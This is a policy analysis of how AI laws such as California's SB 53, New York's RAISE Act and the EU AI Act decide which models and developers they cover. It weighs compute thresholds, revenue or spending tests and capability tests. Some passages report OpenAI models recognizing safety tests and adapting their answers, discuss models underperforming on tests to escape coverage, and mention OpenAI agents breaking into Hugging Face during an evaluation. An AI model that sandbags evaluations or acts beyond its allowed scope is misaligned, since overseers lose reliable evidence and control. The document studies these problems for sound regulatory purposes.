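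Developers and regulators may disagree about what counts toward a spending test. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against counting only the end-to-end training run, or leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches, because developers could then hide much of their work. New York's original text counted only the final run. A company might have spent $90 million on discarded versions and another $90 million on a final run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations in cheap 8-bit arithmetic. Because the final run cost less than $100 million, the result wouldn't have been a frontier model, and none of the company's $180 million would have counted.

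The same paper recommends counting the cost of preparing data and of any teacher model used for distillation. Under that rule, the small distilling firm's total would have depended on what a competitor spent on the teacher, which the firm might have no way of knowing.

Outsiders can check a developer's revenue much more easily than its compute. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a state can demand a private laboratory's accounts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to find out whether a developer has left out a training run.

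California's revenue test applies only to companies that have already exceeded the threshold for computing operations, so a regulator can establish that a company earned $2 billion and still not know whether it has any duties. Companies therefore largely judge their own status, which Bommasani and colleagues had warned against in the state's expert report.

### The argument for regulating companies

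The policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose giving company-level tests a much larger role, so that a law's coverage would depend mainly on facts about the developer (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

The objection to training compute is that it is becoming a worse proxy and harder to define, not that it is a proxy, since laws use proxies all the time. Inference scaling improves models without adding to the training total. Drafters would have to decide, for example, whether to count all the computing used by a model that keeps learning after release. A harder question is whether to cover a small model built on a design produced by a larger, covered model. Each state could answer differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another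 even if their statutes are nearly identical.

Their more original argument is that many of the dangers come from a developer's conduct or from models working together, rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, as when a highly capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens works with a weaker model that has it. Rules that apply to individual models would miss these risks.

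Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on continuous monitoring. Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

Supervising the company also removes the need to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify which of these changes produce one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in its systems, with an extra report before an especially risky decision.

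One sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only illustrative, and a legislature could count computing costs alone. Because the trigger includes planned spending, it can cover a developer in the same year the money is spent. It also doesn't require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year but keeps every training run at 6 × 10^25 operations has no duties in California, but this trigger would cover it.

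The paper also considers combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, which it calls a possible "intermediate step". SB 53 came close to that design in July 2025, before the September text confined the main duties largely to frontier models. The enacted law still requires large developers to describe their internal governance and how they protect unreleased models from theft. It therefore supervises companies to some extent, but it selects them by revenue, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger doesn't use.

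### Objections to a company-level trigger

Shortly before the Carnegie paper came out, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known criticisms of company-level tests, which were that they miss small developers like DeepSeek and catch big companies that are only trying out AI. A trigger based on AI research spending largely avoids the second error, because a supermarket chain's grocery sales don't count. California avoids it too, because its company-level test applies only to companies with a frontier model. But a spending trigger would still miss small developers like DeepSeek.

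Arnold and Bernardo, who wanted to keep compute thresholds, objected that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". That seems right for help with a biological weapon, which is equally dangerous whoever trained the model. It is less convincing for stolen algorithms and insider sabotage, where the danger comes from the company's conduct.

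Ball and Ramakrishnan also answer the objection that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests of banking law, and that splitting spending this way would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. This is persuasive for well-known companies but less so for an obscure group of companies abroad.

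They worry more about the other objection, that a law covering only big spenders will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the law would still be needed for the companies at the front, where new dangers appear first. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else, but mention separate rules for a manageable group of smaller firms, limits on possessing powerful models, and investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that limits on possession would work without international cooperation, and think such limits would pose serious risks to personal liberty.

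This could matter soon. If a company needs $1 billion to reach a dangerous capability and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a competitor needs only about $111 million two years later, far below the sample trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a company-level trigger will need fewer updates because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. That is a good reason to use one to supervise the frontier, but a stable list of companies does little to cover every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

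*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses performance instead to define frontier AI, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It accepts that laws use compute, revenue and spending partly because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. It also notes that people differ over whether they would rather risk burdening a harmless company or letting a dangerous one escape scrutiny. The choice between revenue and spending is partly a choice between those risks. California accepted the risk of missing a well-funded laboratory with few customers in order to spare start-ups.

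### Which companies are large frontier developers in 2026?

California publishes no list of the developers its law covers, and it doesn't require disclosure statements like those New York will require. In July 2026, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still advised companies to work out for themselves whether the law applied. Outsiders have to infer which companies are covered from what those companies publish.

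Anthropic has come closest to stating whether it is a large frontier developer. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announces a framework written to comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Only large frontier developers have to publish such a framework, so Anthropic evidently considers itself one. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

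The distinction matters because a published safety policy doesn't prove that the law covers the company that wrote it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The twelve included Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Companies had been publishing these policies voluntarily since 2023.

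Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That estimate is plausible, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms producing frontier systems at five to ten, and Assemblymember Alex Bores expected his spending test to cover about as many. Replacing spending with revenue may therefore have made little difference to which of the largest developers are covered.

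The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This doesn't show which law each company had in mind.

| Developer | Evidence | Large frontier developer in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published a framework to comply with SB 53 | Yes, by its own account |
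| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Brookings names them; all have recent frameworks | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | Brookings names it; had a safety policy by December 2025 | Probably, if it has itself trained a model above 10^26 |
| xAI | Has a recent framework | Probably |
| Amazon, Nvidia | Had safety policies by December 2025; ample revenue | Unclear without their operation counts |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework; ample group revenue | Unclear without its operation count |
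| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No published framework | Unclear on both tests |
| Mistral | Future of Life Institute urges it to publish a full framework | Unclear on both tests |

The affiliate rule may matter more for xAI than its own sales, since the revenue of any other company that Elon Musk controls also counts. The Chinese developers may lack a framework because they stayed below 10^26 operations or, in the case of DeepSeek and Z.ai, below $500 million in revenue. They may instead believe that California's law doesn't apply to them, or they may be ignoring it.

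## How well does a 10^26 threshold pick out the most capable models in 2026?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act depend on an operation count that developers rarely publish. Anthropic disclosed some information about its counts on December 4, 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, some far fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement.

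The threshold misses some of the most capable models of 2026. SB 53's main duties concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the law lets Anthropic leave most of the Claude models it released this year out of its safety framework.

McCandlish also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. If McCandlish is right about the reason, models that carried out a real cyberattack were trained with no more than 10^26 operations.

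When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to mid-2025, that it believes used at least 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out another 22. Only two of the listed models have estimates above 10^26. A separate summary of Epoch AI's research adds Grok 4, which it describes as the largest known training run.

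| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | Not rated |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but made before training ended |
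| o1, o3, GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No figure; probably above 10^25 | Speculative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | No figure; probably above 10^25 | Speculative |

Epoch calculates a model's operation count directly when the developer publishes enough detail. For many other models, it estimates the count from benchmark scores. It uses models with known counts to fit an S-shaped curve relating operations to scores on each benchmark. It then uses these curves to convert each of the new model's scores into a count, and takes the median.

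Epoch checked this method by hiding the known counts one model at a time and estimating them. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 were too low by that factor, the true count would be 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the legal threshold.

Estimates of this kind can't show whether compute tracks capability, because they are based on the assumption that it does. If a developer trains a model unusually efficiently, the model scores well for its compute, and the curve overestimates the operations used. DeepSeek-V2, for example, used 1.0 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch's method gave an estimate of 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no figure.

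Anthropic's announcement let outsiders check their guesses against an actual figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who replied there, had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series but now thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used fewer than 10^26. Nesov still guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded that number. Epoch's speculative figure for the original Opus 4 may also be too high, though McCandlish's statement covered only models released in 2026.

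Far fewer models are publicly known to exceed 10^26 than were forecast. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* predicted ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario had about 10 by the start of 2027, and its aggressive one about 80. With less than a month left, the public count includes Grok 3, Grok 4, perhaps Opus 4, and any Mythos and Fable models that qualify if Nesov is right. The true number could be much higher, since the big laboratories generally keep their counts secret for competitive reasons. Epoch also counts a model and later versions built on the same training run only once, so a law that treats each version separately could cover more models.

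The forecast assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. If training runs grew about fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest would reach roughly 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. Either some company has completed a run of that size without revealing it, or growth has slowed.

Anthropic's training runs are small, but not for lack of money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic would have cost about $190 million on rented H100s that autumn, or about 2 percent of that spending. Much of the rest presumably went to serving customers and running research experiments, which aren't included in a count of the operations used to train a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion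 a year in research and development spending would be a more natural way to cover a company like this.

### Where the extra capability comes from

Better algorithms, distillation from a stronger model, and more computation when answering can all make a model more capable without raising its training operation count. Reinforcement learning raises the count, but it can add more capability than its share of the operations would suggest. The best models combine several of these methods, so a measurement of one method's effect usually includes some of the effects of the others.

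For algorithms, Anthropic's announcement allows a rough calculation. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was better than Grok 4, and it used less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. At most 17 months separated the two releases. The yearly improvement is therefore at least

5^(12/17) ≈ 3.1

This suggests that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year or faster. Reason Foundation's estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months is equivalent to only about 1.7-fold a year. But the threefold figure comes from comparing two companies, and some of the gap may reflect xAI's inefficiency rather than progress in the field. Anthropic may also have distilled some of its models from larger ones, as Nesov suspects of Opus 4.8, and the total would then omit the larger models' operations.

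The reasoning models of late 2024 combined reinforcement learning with longer run-time computation. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, according to scores collected by Epoch AI. A version of GPT-4o released a month earlier scored 49 percent, though it was trained with perhaps four times as much compute. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and thinks that o1-mini, a much smaller model, probably took fewer than 10^25.

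The gap between reasoning models and other models has kept growing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year after September 2024, while other models improved by 6. The comparison can't separate what the models gained in training from what they gained by computing for longer when answering questions. This matters under SB 53, which counts the operations a developer uses for reinforcement learning but not those the finished model uses to answer questions.

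Reinforcement learning also weakens the best evidence that compute measures ability. That evidence comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers judge pretraining by the model's "loss", roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities at release.

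Jason Li of Epoch AI used chip sales and an index of how well chips run AI models to estimate the world's capacity for running AI agents. He found that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers can use that capacity for longer answers or for more agents working in parallel, but this run-time computation doesn't count toward the 10^26 threshold.

Distillation is the hardest of the four to isolate. Epoch AI compared models on GPQA and three other measures and found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025. Some of these models probably learned from stronger ones, but better data and algorithms would also narrow the gap, and developers seldom disclose which they relied on. An exception is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that no larger or more expensive model was used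 in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why a 13-fold fall in cost is a different measurement

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. They worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

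In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a given level of performance fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

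*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes the decline to hardware and market forces as well as better algorithms. Only the better algorithms affect how much training compute a capable model needs, and some of them lower the price without reducing that compute. If a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the amount of training text, training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, stays the same, but each word of the model's answers costs half as much to produce.

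Using the 13-fold figure to calculate the falling threshold in SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause would therefore give a badly wrong answer. A yearly factor of 13 would put the 2026 threshold at 10^26 ÷ 13^2, or about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the threefold rate would put it at about 1.1 × 10^25, nearly twenty times higher.

Falling prices also matter to legislators because they let more people use an existing ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

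### What would the deleted clause have covered?

SB 1047's clause would have compared new models with one trained in 2024 on more than 10^26 operations. The nearest real example is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which is the first model Epoch places above that figure. Its 4.6 × 10^26 training operations would take about 133 days on xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, so most of the training probably happened in 2024. Lawyers could still have argued about whether a run that finished in 2025 counted as trained in 2024.

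A score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond is a reasonable stand-in for the performance of a strong model in early 2025. Grok 4's 87 percent, from July 2025, is a stricter standard. The clause referred to general performance on common benchmarks, so one exam would not have been enough to satisfy it, but GPQA Diamond scores give an idea of which later models might have qualified.

| Later model | Training compute | Evidence of ability | Would the clause have covered it? |
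|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 and used less than 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Better than the best models of 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Best open models for a consumer graphics card | Far below 10^26 | About a year or less behind the frontier | Yes under the February wording; doubtful under April's |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Undisclosed | 75 percent on GPQA Diamond | Probably, if below 10^26 |
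| GLM-5.3 | Unclear | Cyber skills 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models | Probably, if below 10^26 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 147 and 145 on Epoch's index in spring 2025 | Probably, if below 10^26 |

The Claude models are the clearest case. They were better than the 2025 frontier, so they easily met a standard set by a model trained in 2024. Anthropic knew how efficient its own methods were, so it could hardly have argued that its training compute was too small to make that performance likely. These are also the models that would be most important for a safety law to cover, and California's threshold leaves them out.

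Models that run on consumer graphics cards are a harder case for the threshold. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if the developer compresses each parameter to half a byte. Training a model of that size on 31 trillion tokens, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take only about 7.5 × 10^24 operations. If such models have stayed within a year of the frontier, they matched Grok 3's capabilities by about February 2026.

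The February 2024 draft would have covered them on their expected scores alone. Under the April draft, a developer that had relied on distillation would have had a good argument that its model was not covered, because 7.5 × 10^24 is below the 1.1 × 10^25 that a threefold yearly gain implies for 2026.

This result supports both sides of the 2024 dispute over the clause. The clause would have caught the efficient frontier models that a fixed compute threshold misses. It would also have covered models that people run at home, much as critics feared, though the bill's short-lived exemption for weaker models would have spared many of their developers most of the compliance work.

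### Large models that have fallen behind

The threshold also covers models that are no longer among the most capable. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no expiry date, so Grok 3 will still qualify in 2030, though it was far from the frontier by the end of 2026. OpenAI's o3 set a record of 147 on Epoch's index two months after Grok 3 came out, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Grok 3 is probably at least those 27 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which is almost two years of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for reasoning models.

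Covering an old model adds little work for its developer, because the company needs a safety framework for its newer models anyway and must publish most of its test results when it releases a model. A more burdensome error would be to impose the duties on a company whose only large model had failed. No model publicly estimated to exceed 10^26 is a clear example of this. Grok 4 was a strong model when it came out, and it scored 38 points higher on GPQA than GPT-4o had 11 months earlier.

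The number of outdated models above the threshold will grow, though. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2030, but that only 11 that year will have used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. Slower growth in training runs would reduce both figures. A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous, as the attacks on Firefox suggest, so including an outdated model would not always be a mistake.

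### The 2024 arguments about compute thresholds

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions on using training compute in law. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against it in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, would probably fail to reduce risk.

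Her claim about change has held up well. Within about two years, developers went from having no known model trained with more than 10^26 operations to building models more capable than the first of these with less compute. If McCandlish's account is right, the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of failure she predicted.

Compute still appears to matter. McCandlish calls it an important foundation of AI development, and Anthropic's spending on it is growing about fourfold a year. In the LessWrong discussion, Nesov pointed out that better algorithms help large training runs as well as small ones. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If new methods cut that by two-thirds, matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26, and surpassing it would take more. Among companies using the same methods, the operation count still gives some indication of whose model will be stronger.

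Heim and Koessler, in the other paper, defended compute only as a first filter. A first filter has to include nearly every model that matters, since nobody is required to examine the ones it excludes. A 10^26 threshold that misses several of the best models of 2026 does badly by that standard, and SB 53 gives the state no other way to cover them.

Outside verification, one of the advantages they saw in compute, has also proved less reliable than it looked. An experienced observer can be wrong by a factor of three about one of the world's most widely used model families. backslashN worried that the announcement was worse news for international agreements, because a treaty that monitors only the largest computing clusters would miss a rival that needs less compute.

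Much of the problem comes from setting the threshold at 10^26 rather than from measuring compute. Wiener's figure suited the models of early 2024, but developers can now reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would cover the Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and adding a company-size test would exempt most small developers. The lower threshold would still miss a model trained with 7.5 × 10^24 operations that runs on a home computer. If efficiency tripled each year, developers could match today's 10^26 models with roughly 10^25 operations in about two years, and the legislature would face the same choice again.

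## Could a capability-based trigger work as law?

Several of the most capable models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the main duties in California and New York don't apply to them. A capability-based trigger would apply a law to a model based on what it can do, regardless of the computing used to train it. The trigger could be based on general performance, as in the clause deleted from SB 1047, or on particular dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Some objections are serious for one of these versions but barely apply to the other.

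### The case for testing the model

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls training compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A legal definition based on an operation count is therefore two steps removed from the harm it is meant to prevent, and can easily stop serving that purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A capability test removes the first step, but capability is still only a proxy for risk, because a capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none.

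A capability test also remains useful as training gets cheaper, because it measures whether a model can do something, such as exploit a software flaw, regardless of how the model gained the skill. Measures of computing power can become outdated, and LawAI gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that AI laws tied to the scale of pretraining could become obsolete in a similar way, because companies now also improve their models through longer reasoning at run time.

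A capability-based trigger would also give developers more reason to make their models safer. Suppose a company removes research on dangerous viruses from its training data and replaces it with other text. The number of training operations stays the same, so the company's duties under SB 53 don't change. If the trigger were instead based on whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company might avoid the heavier duties altogether.

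The leading developers' own safety frameworks already rely on capability thresholds, so many of the tests exist and the companies already pay for them. Under a capability-based law, the legislature, rather than the developers, would decide where to set the threshold and what must happen when a model reaches it.

All this supports testing for dangerous abilities more than using general benchmarks, which measure something closer to usefulness. General benchmarks still identify strong models that deserve a closer look more directly than an operation count does.

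### Difficulties, and how far a law could meet them

Test results come too late for duties that begin before training. LawAI accepts this but points out that a capability-based definition can still govern the period between training and release. Security during training would remain uncovered. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring tests during training, for example each time the operation count doubles beyond some point, although the law would then rely partly on the operation count again.

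Benchmarks also become less able to distinguish between models as models improve and their scores approach 100 percent. This is a serious problem for a law that compares models with each other. It matters less for a law with a fixed passing score, because models that score close to 100 percent have clearly passed. But a fixed score on a general exam covers almost every new model within a few years. Fixed scores therefore suit tests of dangerous abilities, where a model that passes is worrying regardless of how many others pass.

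Test questions can leak into training data, and a model trained on the answers looks more capable than it is. Companies may benefit from this now, because high scores attract customers. If scores determined whether the law applied, an inflated score could bring duties that the model doesn't warrant, so companies would have a reason to keep the questions out of their training data. Regulators could also keep the questions secret, but then developers couldn't work out in advance whether the law applied to them.

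The same motive could lead a developer to test badly on purpose. Suppose a model completes a hacking exercise in 20 percent of its attempts. With one attempt its chance of success is 20 percent, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent

A trigger set at 50 percent would cover the model or miss it depending on the number of attempts, which few legislators would think to specify in a statute. A developer could also lower the score by withholding useful software tools from the model or stopping the test early. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices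 visible without dictating them.

Disclosure would help, but having someone other than the developer run the tests would be a surer remedy. The European Commission's AI Office has begun to work out how, with a report on how qualified and independent outside testers should be (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and a request for expert advice on embedded evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*). Marketing provides another check on general benchmarks, because a company can't easily tell customers that its model matches the best and tell a regulator that it doesn't. That check doesn't cover tests of a model's skill with pathogens, where a false result would do the most harm, because no company advertises that skill.

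### When the model recognizes the test

An honest developer can get a misleading test result too. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. It also reports a warning from the British government's AI Security Institute that methods of monitoring models are advancing too slowly compared with the models.

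A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of behavior more than tests of ability. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model *would* sabotage a computer system learns little if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. A coverage trigger needs to establish only whether the model *could* do it. If a model recognizes a virology exam and still answers as well as it can, the score is accurate, so the trigger fails only when the model holds back.

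A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a capability or performed below its ability on the test. Suppose a developer tests carefully, reports a low score and releases the model without safeguards, and the model later does what the test suggested it couldn't. The developer made no false statement, and if the law's duties depend on the score, they never began. The state couldn't apply its law against unsafe conduct to this developer, because that law reaches only covered developers.

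A capability-based trigger could treat high and low test scores differently. A high score is good evidence of an ability, so it could trigger duties by itself, but a low score could exempt a model only if other evidence supported it. To provide that evidence, the developer could train a copy of the model on the task and see whether a hidden skill appears. It could also use results from monitoring the model in everyday use. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use.

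A stricter law would cover every model whose developer could not rule out the ability. Anthropic applied a similar standard to itself when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But if models can recognize most tests as tests, developers may never be able to rule anything out. The law would then cover every model that had to be tested, so the real trigger would be the rule deciding which models need testing.

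### Vague words and American courts

Drafters of a capability-based trigger can either specify the tests and scores, which will quickly become outdated, or describe the ability in general terms and leave the details to an agency. LawAI thinks the specific version belongs in regulations and the general version in a statute. Splitting the rule this way has become riskier in the United States.

Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. LawAI illustrates the change with a 2010 Department of Energy rule that defined "small electric motors" to include those of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department.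 Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself which reading was better.

The word "similar" in SB 1047's clause is at least as open to dispute as "small". According to LawAI, if Congress enacted that clause without expressly letting an agency decide how much compute was enough in a given year, companies could challenge any figure the agency set. Even with that authority, the agency might not be allowed to consider anything besides compute.

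A second doctrine, the major questions doctrine, makes it hard for an agency to start with a compute threshold and add a capability test later. Courts applying it want clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. LawAI imagines an agency with authority to set "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test because a new kind of system needs little compute. A skeptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorized the new test.

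Congress can avoid much of the trouble by naming capability as a permitted criterion from the start and saying who may define it. Some American regulation already relies on comparison. The Institute for Law & AI points out in a blog post that the Food and Drug Administration approves generic drugs by comparing them with drugs it has already approved. These two doctrines bind federal agencies, but a California or New York agency applying its own state's law would answer mainly to state courts, which have their own rules about deference. Vague wording would still be a problem there, because a company facing a fine could argue that it had no fair way of knowing the law applied.

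### The European Union's designation power

The EU's AI Act already has a capability-based trigger. The European Commission's official copy of *Article 51* gives two cases in which a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" and its provider has extra duties. In the first, suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that the model has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. In the second, the Commission decides that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in the first case. Neither case requires a minimum number of operations, so the Commission could designate a model trained with 10^24.

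Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. The first four, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or a substitute such as cost or energy use), and the model's types of input and output. The fifth is capability, including benchmark results. The Commission says in its published FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for this criterion. The last two concern reach, meaning the number of business customers and other registered users.

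The annex gives the criteria no weights, and *Recital 111* in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble calls for an overall assessment. The power is broader than a pure capability test because "impact" is an alternative to "capabilities", so a mediocre model with a very large audience might qualify.

It is also unclear which models a designated model must match. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as they improve. The recital instead refers to capabilities equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". A new model that performs only as well as a 2023 model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations would fail the first standard but might meet the second. The first, stricter standard should normally apply, because an article's wording normally prevails over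 a recital's.

The Commission can open a case itself or act on a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give the facts and reasons for its suspicion (Article 90, ai-act-law.eu), and at least a simple majority of its members must agree (implementing rules, EUR-Lex). An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers to assess the matter, but doesn't oblige it to designate the model. Alerts are useful for models below the threshold, because their developers may never have told a regulator about them.

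The European Commission's *Article 52* lets providers object at two points. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must prove this, or the model stays covered. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

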